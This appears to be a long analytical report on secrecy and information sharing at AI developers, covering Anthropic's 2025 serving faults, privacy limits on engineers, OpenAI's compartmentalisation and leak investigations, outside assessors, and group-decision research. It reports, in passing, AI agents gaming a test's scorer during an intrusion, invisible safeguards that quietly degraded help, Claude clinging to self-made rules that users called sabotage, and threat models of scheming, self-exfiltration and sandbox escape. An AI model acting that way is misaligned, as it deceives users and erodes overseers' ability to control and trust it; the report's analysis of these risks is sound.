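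The remaining fault also affected the choice of tokens. Claude normally picks from the most probable ones, which together make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at the setting where Claude should always choose it. Parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently, so they ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. If a model gives "Paris" a 90 per cent probability of being the next word and the system drops it, the choice is limited to alternatives that share the other 10 per cent.

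| Fault | Began | Known reach | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix deployed from 4 September; complete on Amazon's cloud service by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 28 August for the Opus models; 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
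| Most probable token lost | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It does not give a separate detection date for each fault. Willison quotes a status notice saying that Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed an update to the software that runs the model. The dates in the notice match those of the corrupted output fault, so engineers had probably removed this fault from Opus 4.1 about five days before they removed it from Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. Checking every model that had received the same update might have let engineers fix both models at the same time.

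Containment was also incomplete in September. Anthropic announced on 9 September, in a series of public notices titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two of the problems. Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

### What the engineers couldn't see

Anthropic's controls limit "how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly when the user has not reported the conversation as feedback. An engineer who knew that complaints were rising could not simply open a sample of recent conversations to see what had gone wrong.

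To trace a fault of this kind, an engineer usually needs a bad answer and the exact request that produced it. The engineer can then rerun the request, change one condition at a time, and look for what the bad answers have in common. The privacy controls kept engineers from collecting examples from the large majority of users, who had not sent any. A complaint on a public forum that Claude has become stupid doesn't include the request or identify the server that handled it.

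This was withholding, but under a standing rule that Anthropic had made before anyone knew of these faults.

The privacy rule probably mattered most for the corrupted output, since a single conversation with a stray Thai word would have shown an engineer that the servers were at fault. Reading conversations would have helped less with the wrongly routed requests, where each bad answer might look like an ordinary mistake. The useful clue was that short requests were reaching servers meant for long ones, and engineers could see that from a record of each request's length and destination, without any of its text. With the lost tokens, even a full conversation might not have been enough, because the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run beforehand and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

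Anthropic does not estimate how much delay the privacy controls caused. It describes its reliance on noisy tests as the more fundamental problem. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on small groups of users before a full release, but these steps did not prevent the faults.

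The faults also overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Staff knew that online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. They could have compared the times of the complaints with a list of recent changes without reading anyone's conversation.

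The dates also show that the privacy rule can explain only part of the delay. Anthropic did not open an investigation until about three weeks after the first fault began, mainly because the complaints looked like normal variation. Wider access might have led someone to take the complaints seriously sooner, but only if that person had chosen to use it. The repairs of 4 September came roughly a week after the investigation began, and the privacy controls, the weak tests and the overlapping symptoms all contributed to that further delay.

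### The case for the restriction

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies paste in source code and client files. Most of them don't expect an engineer to read what they enter. They can lose privacy even when the engineer means well, because anyone searching for a stray Thai word also reads the text around it.

Some employees will have bad motives for reading conversations. An engineer may want to look up a former partner or a competitor's product, and a general right to read conversations in search of faults would give that engineer an excuse. Restricting access also limits what an intruder can take with one employee's stolen password, and it makes misuse easier to spot because an unusual request stands out when few people open conversations.

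Customers may also have agreed to use the service on the condition that few people can read their data. A law firm, for example, owes confidentiality to clients who never chose the AI developer and may not know that the firm uses its service. Software faults are routine, so a promise to limit access would give customers little protection if the developer set it aside to investigate each one.

Anthropic's rule seems justified in this instance. The faults produced bad answers and wasted users' time, but Anthropic reported no lasting harm, and its engineers eventually found the causes without general access to users' conversations. The justification would be weaker if the conversations held evidence of a continuing danger, such as an agent deleting customers' files, because the people at risk would include the customers whose privacy the rule protects.

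### Keeping the restriction at lower cost

Anthropic relies heavily on conversations that users volunteer when they report a problem, either with the thumbs-down button in the Claude apps or with a command in Claude Code. In the postmortem, Anthropic promised tools for investigating such reports faster "without sacrificing user privacy".

In April 2026, for example, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, asked a user who had complained of rushed work to run the reporting command and post the resulting identifier. Another user posted five identifiers, and Cherny read the transcripts. He ruled out one suspected cause, a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, because usage data showed that the user's requests had all specified high effort. He also noticed that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, a pattern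 he could not have seen in a general complaint.

Volunteered reports have gaps. A programmer working on confidential code may be unable to send it, and in the same discussion another user asked how much code a report would include. Users also have to notice that something is wrong and think it worth reporting. Anthropic made this harder in June 2026, when it released its Fable 5 model with safeguards that reduced the quality of its help with some tasks. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's documentation as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". AI researchers were angry, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A user who gets a poor answer from such a model cannot tell a fault from a deliberate limit, and may assume that Anthropic already knows.

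Software can scan conversations that users haven't volunteered and show engineers only totals, such as the share of English questions that got Thai characters in the answer, broken down by model and server. This might have exposed the corrupted output within hours. It would be less effective against the lost tokens, because a wrong word in the right language is hard to count. Each total also has to cover enough customers that it doesn't reveal what one of them was doing.

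Counting already works well for simpler failures such as error messages, which software can recognise easily, unlike mediocre answers. On 16 June 2026, about 10 per cent of requests to several Claude models began returning errors, and Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The problem lasted about two hours.

According to the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes into service and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. Engineers send their own questions to the live servers in these tests, so they can investigate bad answers without reading anybody's private text. This protects privacy well but finds only faults that the test questions trigger. The postmortem does not announce any analysis of live conversations that would show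 engineers only totals, not the text.

Once engineers understand a fault, they can also reproduce it without customers' data. Anthropic reduced the lost-token fault to a short program that produced the wrong result on demand, and sent the program to the engineers responsible for the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the TPU chips. These engineers could work on the fault without seeing any conversations.

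Logged emergency access is meant for cases where totals and volunteered reports are not enough. Hospitals use a version of it, often called "break-glass" access, to let staff open patient records they could not normally see. At an AI developer, a responder would ask to read a limited set of conversations for a named incident and explain why the other sources would not be enough. A second person would approve the request, the access would expire after a few hours, and the system would log every conversation opened. Someone outside the response team would then check the log against the stated reason.

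Emergency access can become routine if managers approve every request, and logging it is a deterrent only if someone reads the log. It would also have done little in early August 2025, when 0.8 per cent of one model's requests were being misrouted and the complaints would not have seemed like an emergency. By 29 August, a responder could have justified reading a few dozen conversations, though asking the people who had complained for permission might have been almost as quick. Emergency access is more valuable when users are unlikely to report the problem, for instance because they are misusing the model or an agent has concealed what it did. Anthropic does not mention an emergency procedure in the postmortem, although rules about "how and when" engineers may read conversations could include one.

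### Whether diagnosis became faster

Four faults in Claude Code in 2026 are a rough test of what Anthropic had learned. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, described the January fault on Hacker News. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, describes the other three.

| Change that made Claude Code worse | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
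| Fault in the software around the model | 26 January | 28 January | 2 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

These times do not show a clear improvement over 2025, when repairs took between two and a half and 30 days, excluding the later fix for Opus 3 and the slower rollout on other companies' clouds. The 34 days are a poor measure of diagnosis time because Anthropic had reduced the default reasoning on purpose, told users about it, and took that long to accept that the change was a mistake.

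The deleted reasoning is the best comparison with the faults of 2025, since it was a real bug with confusing symptoms. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the model no longer had a record of why it was doing things and repeated itself. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

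They again found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and their tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal only, also made the bug harder to reproduce. When engineers can't read most users' conversations, their own experience of the product is an important substitute, but here it differed from what customers saw. Anthropic responded by having more staff use the exact public version.

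The 2026 investigation went better in one respect. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the systems serving the model were working properly. All three faults of 2025 had occurred in those systems. The continuous tests promised in 2025 may have made this possible, but the company does not say so. It also does not mention the promised debugging tools or describe privacy limits as an obstacle. It says that users who sent reports or posted specific examples online ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

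The evidence was split between users, who had the conversations, and Anthropic's engineers, who had the list of changes. One user had studied months of saved sessions and concluded that Claude was reasoning much less than before. bcherny replied that a recent change had hidden the reasoning from saved sessions without reducing it, which may have misled the analysis, but confirmed that other changes had affected how long the model reasoned.

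Anthropic was slow to explain itself publicly. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but called a month's wait for it "crummy". Anthropic could have said in March that it was investigating without revealing anything about anyone's conversations, so privacy rules do not explain the delay.

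In late November 2026, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their work, especially machine learning research. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied to one prominent complaint the next day. Two days after that, according to Pearl, he suggested that in some cases Claude had become too attached to rules it had made for itself during long tasks. He qualified this with "as far as we can tell", so the explanation was not yet confirmed.

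## Secrecy around unreleased models

Developers keep some of their staff from learning about models in development, mainly to protect the company's technology, whereas keeping engineers out of customers' conversations protects people outside the company. In July 2025, the Financial Times cited several unnamed people close to OpenAI in reporting that the company had divided its most sensitive work into closed projects, and that only staff admitted to a project could discuss the model under development.

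### OpenAI's restricted projects

The practice is called "tenting". OpenAI admitted employees to a project by "reading them in", a phrase that intelligence services use for giving someone access to a secret programme. The tents kept each team's code, data and conversations separate, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). In 2024, OpenAI used tenting for o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office areas, as McKay reported in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. A safety responder without clearance could therefore have worked in the same office as the o1 team without learning what the model could do.

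OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners, kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection, and required explicit approval before an internal system could reach an outside network. These measures make theft harder without stopping colleagues from talking to each other.

McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024 and says they accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek did not comment. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to the security team as saying the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". But tents would do little against distillation, which requires only the answers that the finished product gives to any customer. They make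 more sense as a defence against spies. US authorities had warned technology start-ups in 2024 that China and other adversaries were trying harder to obtain their data.

Employees mostly complained about the effect on their work. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Teams found it harder to work together, and development slowed. The same person said OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to only the specific things they needed. None of the people quoted said that anyone had missed a safety warning because of a tent. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion does not mention any secrecy rule either.

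Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's Codex, described a similar culture after he left the company. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that OpenAI divided information among several Slack workspaces, each with its own permissions.

The separation between projects was uneven, however. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The report, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. If both accounts are right, a spy with access to the shared code could have learned more about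 some projects than an employee who followed the rules about conversation.

OpenAI has tightened security further since the Hugging Face intrusion. According to one of NDTV's sources, executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI has also restricted access to sensitive work and was planning another internal "security sprint" in November. It has not said whether the tents still exist under that name, but the separate repositories serve much the same purpose.

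### Theft by rivals and states

The security case for tents assumes that a developer has something worth stealing, that capable people are trying to steal it, and that giving fewer employees access makes theft harder. The first two assumptions are well supported. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the main code repository.

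An earlier theft supports the third assumption. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, adds that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI later said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so smaller channels would have limited what one intruder could read.

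Much of the early technical advice on preventing theft was about protecting a model's weights rather than information about the model. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to steal them. It set out five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It recommended keeping few copies of the weights, storing them on closely monitored systems, and reducing the number of people authorised to access them.

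In May 2025, Anthropic announced controls that require a second person to approve certain kinds of access to model weights and that limit how fast data can leave its servers. Weights are very large files, so stealing them under this limit would take a long time, and security staff could notice. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 asks developers to protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

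None of these controls requires a developer to hide test results from its own safety responders. A responder can learn that a model is good at finding passwords without being able to copy its weights. But a limit on data leaving the servers doesn't stop a person from describing a training method in conversation. Tenting is best justified for protecting methods, because a company has to control who hears about a method to keep it secret.

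The main weakness of this argument for tents is that they can leave colleagues less informed without closing easier routes for thieves. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools, and their changes were not always checked. OpenAI said it now carries out regular reviews. Some staff who had raised security concerns with leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

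### Findings that could help an attacker

A capability test may produce a working attack on software, a way around a safeguard, or instructions for making something dangerous. The case for keeping such a finding secret depends on whether it would give an attacker real help that they could not easily get elsewhere. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work, partly because some of the information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

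But the people who have to stop the attack need to be told how it works, and an attacker who already has access to the model may discover it without help. Delay is also risky, as the Medicare portal showed.

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity at first recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Public health officials might have needed those details to watch for dangerous mutations, but nobody had a workable system for sharing them only with legitimate recipients. The board reversed its advice after reviewing revised papers, and the journals published both. Selective sharing is easier for an AI developer, because it knows who its responders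 are and already controls their access to its systems.

In its first announcement, the board also said that the virus could be made to spread between mammals, but it did not explain how. A developer could similarly tell every responder that a model can escape a certain kind of sandbox, but share the method only with the engineers who repair sandboxes.

### Leaks by employees

Employees can pass secrets to reporters, rivals or foreign governments, and the company can't take the information back. Giving fewer employees access means fewer people might talk, and it makes a leak easier to trace because investigators have fewer people to question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT that can search employees' Slack messages and email. The tool identifies the files or channels that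 contained the leaked information and shows who had access. The claim comes from a single source, who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone.

AI tools also make broad access riskier. A large, disorganised archive once offered some protection because nobody could read it all, but an agent can search it quickly. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

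The same rules can silence people who are worried about safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company fired all three a week later. The investigation concerned leaks about the design of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

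OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so his job required him to talk to outsiders. He communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher helping METR, on OpenAI's Slack and on the private messaging app Signal. OpenAI told him he had used "unsanctioned channels". Balesni said he had sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him. OpenAI confirmed it had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

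These accounts do not establish whether the dismissals were fair, but the effect of the dismissals on colleagues may matter more for incident response. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside parties and to raise safety concerns. This is weak evidence of how common the fear is, because he is a party to the dispute and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear would be predictable if staff saw people lose their jobs without learning exactly which rule those people had broken, since anyone unsure whether a warning counts as a leak has good reason to keep quiet.

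Wang's case also suggests that careless access control can harm both the company and the employee. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself had not been the problem.

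### Weights, methods and the fact of a danger

Companies often defend all these restrictions with the single word "security", but the restrictions differ in what they protect and whom they hinder.

| What a developer may keep secret | What a thief or rival gains from it | Who needs it in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, without safeguards | Almost nobody needs a copy |
| Training methods and model design | Help in building a similar model | Staff judging how far they can monitor the model |
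| Details of a dangerous test result | Possibly a recipe for an attack | Those who repair the flaw or build the safeguard |
| The fact that a model has a dangerous capability | Usually little, though it shows what is possible | Responders, deployment operators and the leaders who can stop the model |

Even without details, news that a model has a dangerous capability can help a rival somewhat, because the rival learns that the capability is achievable and may invest more in reaching it. The news may also attract thieves. These are better reasons to keep the information from the public than from a responder inside the company, who can do little with a warning without being told what the model can do.

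Model design is harder to classify, because the same detail can be a trade secret and a safety finding. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but was concerned that it could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

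Responders had just used models' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. If a new design makes that reasoning less informative, responders need to know before they rely on it. They wouldn't need the formulas or the code. With a short warning such as "the log may omit most of the reasoning on long tasks", a responder would know to look at the model's actions instead. The warning would also give a competitor some idea of the design, so the developer can't completely separate it from the trade secret.

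### Too few people able to notice

Secrecy can also reduce the number of people able to recognise a danger. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most advanced systems will be used internally first, and that competition may encourage developers never to release some of them. Customers and outside researchers would then have no chance to find and report faults in those systems, and the staff who did see them would be working for a company with a lot to gain from them.

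Their greatest worry is a scheming system, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system to automate its AI research, and the system could gain access to more resources before anybody caught it. The Hugging Face intrusion somewhat supports the general concern, since an unreleased model did most of the damage, but the agents' focus on the test's scorer falls well short of long-term scheming.

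Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to internal systems, based on necessity and possibly on security clearance, with a dedicated team and a separate oversight board to supervise internal use. Selected employees with clearance and relevant government agencies would receive information about the system's capabilities, tests and safeguards. This proposal still restricts access, but unlike strict tenting, it includes people whose job is to look for danger as well as those who need information to build the product.

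A fault is more likely to be noticed when more people know about a project. Suppose, hypothetically, that each person has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a certain fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people notices is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40 per cent for ten people and 92 per cent for fifty. In practice, people on one project share assumptions, deadlines and often a manager, so their chances are not independent. Ten more project members would therefore add less than the formula implies, while a single responder from another team could add more than it implies. The chance of a leak also rises with the number of people who know, so this calculation alone can't determine how many should.

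*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes how such secrecy could go wrong. A fictional company called OpenBrain limits knowledge of a powerful model's abilities to the project team, its leaders, security staff and a few dozen US officials. China, which already has spies inside the company, steals the model anyway. The company's safety staff later find evidence that a more advanced model is working against them, and the public learns of this evidence only through a leaked memo. In the more hopeful of two endings, the company brings in outside safety researchers and returns to a design that leaves the model's reasoning readable.

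The scenario is fiction written as a forecast, so it isn't evidence that secrecy has such effects. But defenders of tenting have to address the possibility that a company could shut out critics but not spies, because spies work hard to get in and critics mostly obey the rules. The reports about OpenAI's shared code repository make the scenario's account of the first half of 2027 look less far-fetched on this point, although OpenAI says its weights were never in that repository.

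However, a few well-placed people may be enough. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had a message board but still advised that the run could continue. Informing fifty more people might have changed nothing if they lacked the authority or inclination to stop a test. The argument that too few people are informed is strongest when nobody in the circle has the skills or independence to recognise a problem, and weaker when somebody saw the problem but the warning went no further.

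### Outside assessors inside the walls

Developers have begun to respond to the complaint by giving outside assessors private access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model design remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was redacted.

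For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with several developers, who gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR could therefore examine a model before the public knew about it, which critics of internal secrecy want an independent party to do.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of the new arrangement at Anthropic, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers may therefore still have to take much of the assessment on trust.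 METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts would most benefit from seeing it.

That is a reasonable trade if the alternative is no outside access. Readers learn METR's conclusion, and METR can say where a redaction matters. But other researchers cannot check whether the same evidence supports a different conclusion. Anthropic's exclusion of model design also leaves out the area where safety and trade secrets overlap most. An assessor can test how readable a model's reasoning is today, but would find it harder to judge how a planned design change might affect that readability.

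OpenAI has moved in the same direction. When METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Its protocols cover employees' discussions with assessors, disputes and the timing of publication. Clear permission to speak could reduce the uncertainty Korbak described, if staff trust it after the dismissals.

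However, assessors don't replace informed responders. An assessor studies a system over weeks and publishes a judgement, whereas a responder may have 30 minutes to decide whether to pause an agent. An assessor who finds a danger still has to reach someone inside the company who can act quickly.

### Lessons from United States intelligence

American intelligence agencies have failed seriously both by sharing too little and by sharing too widely. In January 2000, the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the 11 September 2001 hijackers, to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March, it learned that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put either man on a watchlist at the time, and the FBI began looking for them only in late August 2001.

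The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, described another failure inside the FBI. An agent investigating the bombing of the American warship USS Cole was eager to join the search for al-Mihdhar, but a colleague told him that rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations prevented it. The Commission concluded that the rules would have allowed him to take part, and that everyone involved had been confused about them. A mistaken idea of secrecy therefore kept an agent with relevant knowledge out of the search.

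In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission criticised the need-to-know principle because it assumes that the holder of information can tell in advance who will need it. It also criticised the agencies' incentives, because officers could be punished for disclosing too much but nobody was punished for failing to share. It recommended rewarding sharing. The Commission thought that the agencies might have found two of the hijackers with more resources and a very different approach, but it did not claim that a single message would certainly have stopped the attacks.

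Congress passed a law in 2004 that created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required a system for sharing terrorism information. The State Department also made many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified Pentagon network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. She could read cables from embassies around the world, far more than her work in Iraq required.

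No monitoring system stopped the copying. Investigators identified Manning after she told an acquaintance online what she had done and he reported her. The State Department then cut the Pentagon network's access to its cables, and the military restricted the copying of classified files onto discs and memory sticks. In 2011, President Barack Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats while continuing to share information. The leak damaged diplomatic relations, but how much it harmed people is disputed. At Manning's sentencing in 2013, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review could not identify anyone killed because of the leak.

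The two failures involved very different kinds of sharing, so an organisation can guard against both. To help the FBI find al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, the CIA needed to give a small number of investigators a few facts about the two men. Manning had access to an enormous archive and could copy it without anyone noticing. At OpenAI on 5 July 2026, sending the leaders handling the server failure one paragraph about the message board would not have exposed weights or training methods, or given anyone a database to copy.

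The history also shows that unclear rules can lead people to keep more secret than anyone intended. The FBI employees who kept the Cole investigator out thought they were following the law. Korbak's colleagues, if he describes them correctly, may likewise avoid conversations that OpenAI would permit. A company that restricts information can reduce this excess secrecy by stating what staff may always share, and with whom, as well as what they must keep secret.

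The comparison is much less useful for deciding how often secrecy does more harm than good. Inquiries follow disasters, so the record rarely includes cases where a compartment stopped a spy or where an agency shared a warning that nobody needed. The Commission also knew afterwards which few facts had mattered, while officials in 2001 had to pick them out from a mass of other reports. Two well-documented cases, the attacks and the Manning leak, are too few to estimate a rate even for the agencies themselves.

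An AI developer is much smaller than an intelligence agency, so its leaders can put a tester and a responder in the same room without negotiating between departments. But its employees can move to a rival and take ideas with them, so knowledge of a training method may leak without any theft of files. It also has a commercial reason to keep secrets, unrelated to safety. Intelligence agencies have inspectors and congressional committees with legal powers to examine classified work, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside assessors and can limit what those assessors see. This leaves fewer people able to correct a mistake made inside a closed project.

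## Measured effects in other kinds of team

Psychologists can give some laboratory groups all the facts and divide the same facts among the members of other groups. This is roughly like rerunning an event with the missing fact supplied, which nobody can do for the intelligence failures or the AI incidents of 2026. Hospital researchers can count errors before and after doctors change how they brief each other. The evidence on withholding information for legal reasons is weaker because it comes from interviews, but many of the people interviewed do much the same work as safety responders.

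### The hidden-profile experiment

In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in a group knows favour the wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are split among its members. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with three people, two options and 11 equally convincing facts. The same numbers can be used for a hypothetical decision about whether to pause an AI agent.

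Seven facts favour pausing and four favour letting the agent run. All three people know the four facts for letting it run, including that the test normally produces network scans, and one of the facts for pausing. The other six facts for pausing are split among them, two each.

| Person | Known facts for pausing | Known facts for letting it run | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release tester | 3 (1 common, 2 private) | 4 | Let it run |
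| Safety responder | 3 (1 common, 2 private) | 4 | Let it run |
| Deployment operator | 3 (1 common, 2 private) | 4 | Let it run |
| All three together | 7 | 4 | Pause |

They unanimously let the agent run if they vote straight away, but they should pause it if they first tell each other everything. Stasser and Titus expected real discussions to fall short of full sharing, for two reasons. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, while a private fact has only one. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, so they leave out facts that count against it.

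The difference in chances can be enough to mislead the group. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know with probability *p*. A common fact then comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If *p* is 0.3, this is about 66 per cent, against 30 per cent for a private fact. On average, the group would hear 2.6 of the four reasons to let the agent run and only 2.5 of the seven reasons to pause it. It would hear more reasons to pause than to run, on average, only if *p* were above about 0.38.

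Stasser and Titus tested their prediction on 228 students at Miami University in Ohio. In groups of four, the students chose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and his two rivals had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the group together had all the information. The researchers told all the students that others in their group might have information they lacked.

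| How the researchers divided the facts | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Divided so that most members would prefer B | 25% | 24% |
| Divided so that members would split between B and C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. Where the division of facts favoured B, his support among individual members rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent after. With divided facts, students also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, though most of them had read these points beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, the new information their colleagues could have given them. Only seven of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, and each of these included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.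 A split between B and C did not make groups look harder at the evidence, though Stasser and Titus had hoped it would.

Groups can choose badly even when their members have a reason to choose well, which students judging a fictional election may lack. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave group members the same preferences and paid them to choose well, and most groups still chose the worse option. Sharing all the facts may not prevent this, because people tend to judge new facts by how well they fit the choice they have already made. Later experiments suggest that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if every relevant fact came out. This is one possible explanation for why OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June 2026.

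The students' situation also differed from that of an AI developer's staff. The researchers had collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students worked from memory, while a responder can reread a ticket or a log. They had no expert knowledge and nobody was in charge. But they sat in one room and were told to reach a decision together, whereas testers, responders and operators may never meet. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that a joint meeting would be enough to bring out what each group knows. A chair could help by asking each person, before anyone states a preference, for facts that the others may lack.

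### Averages across many studies

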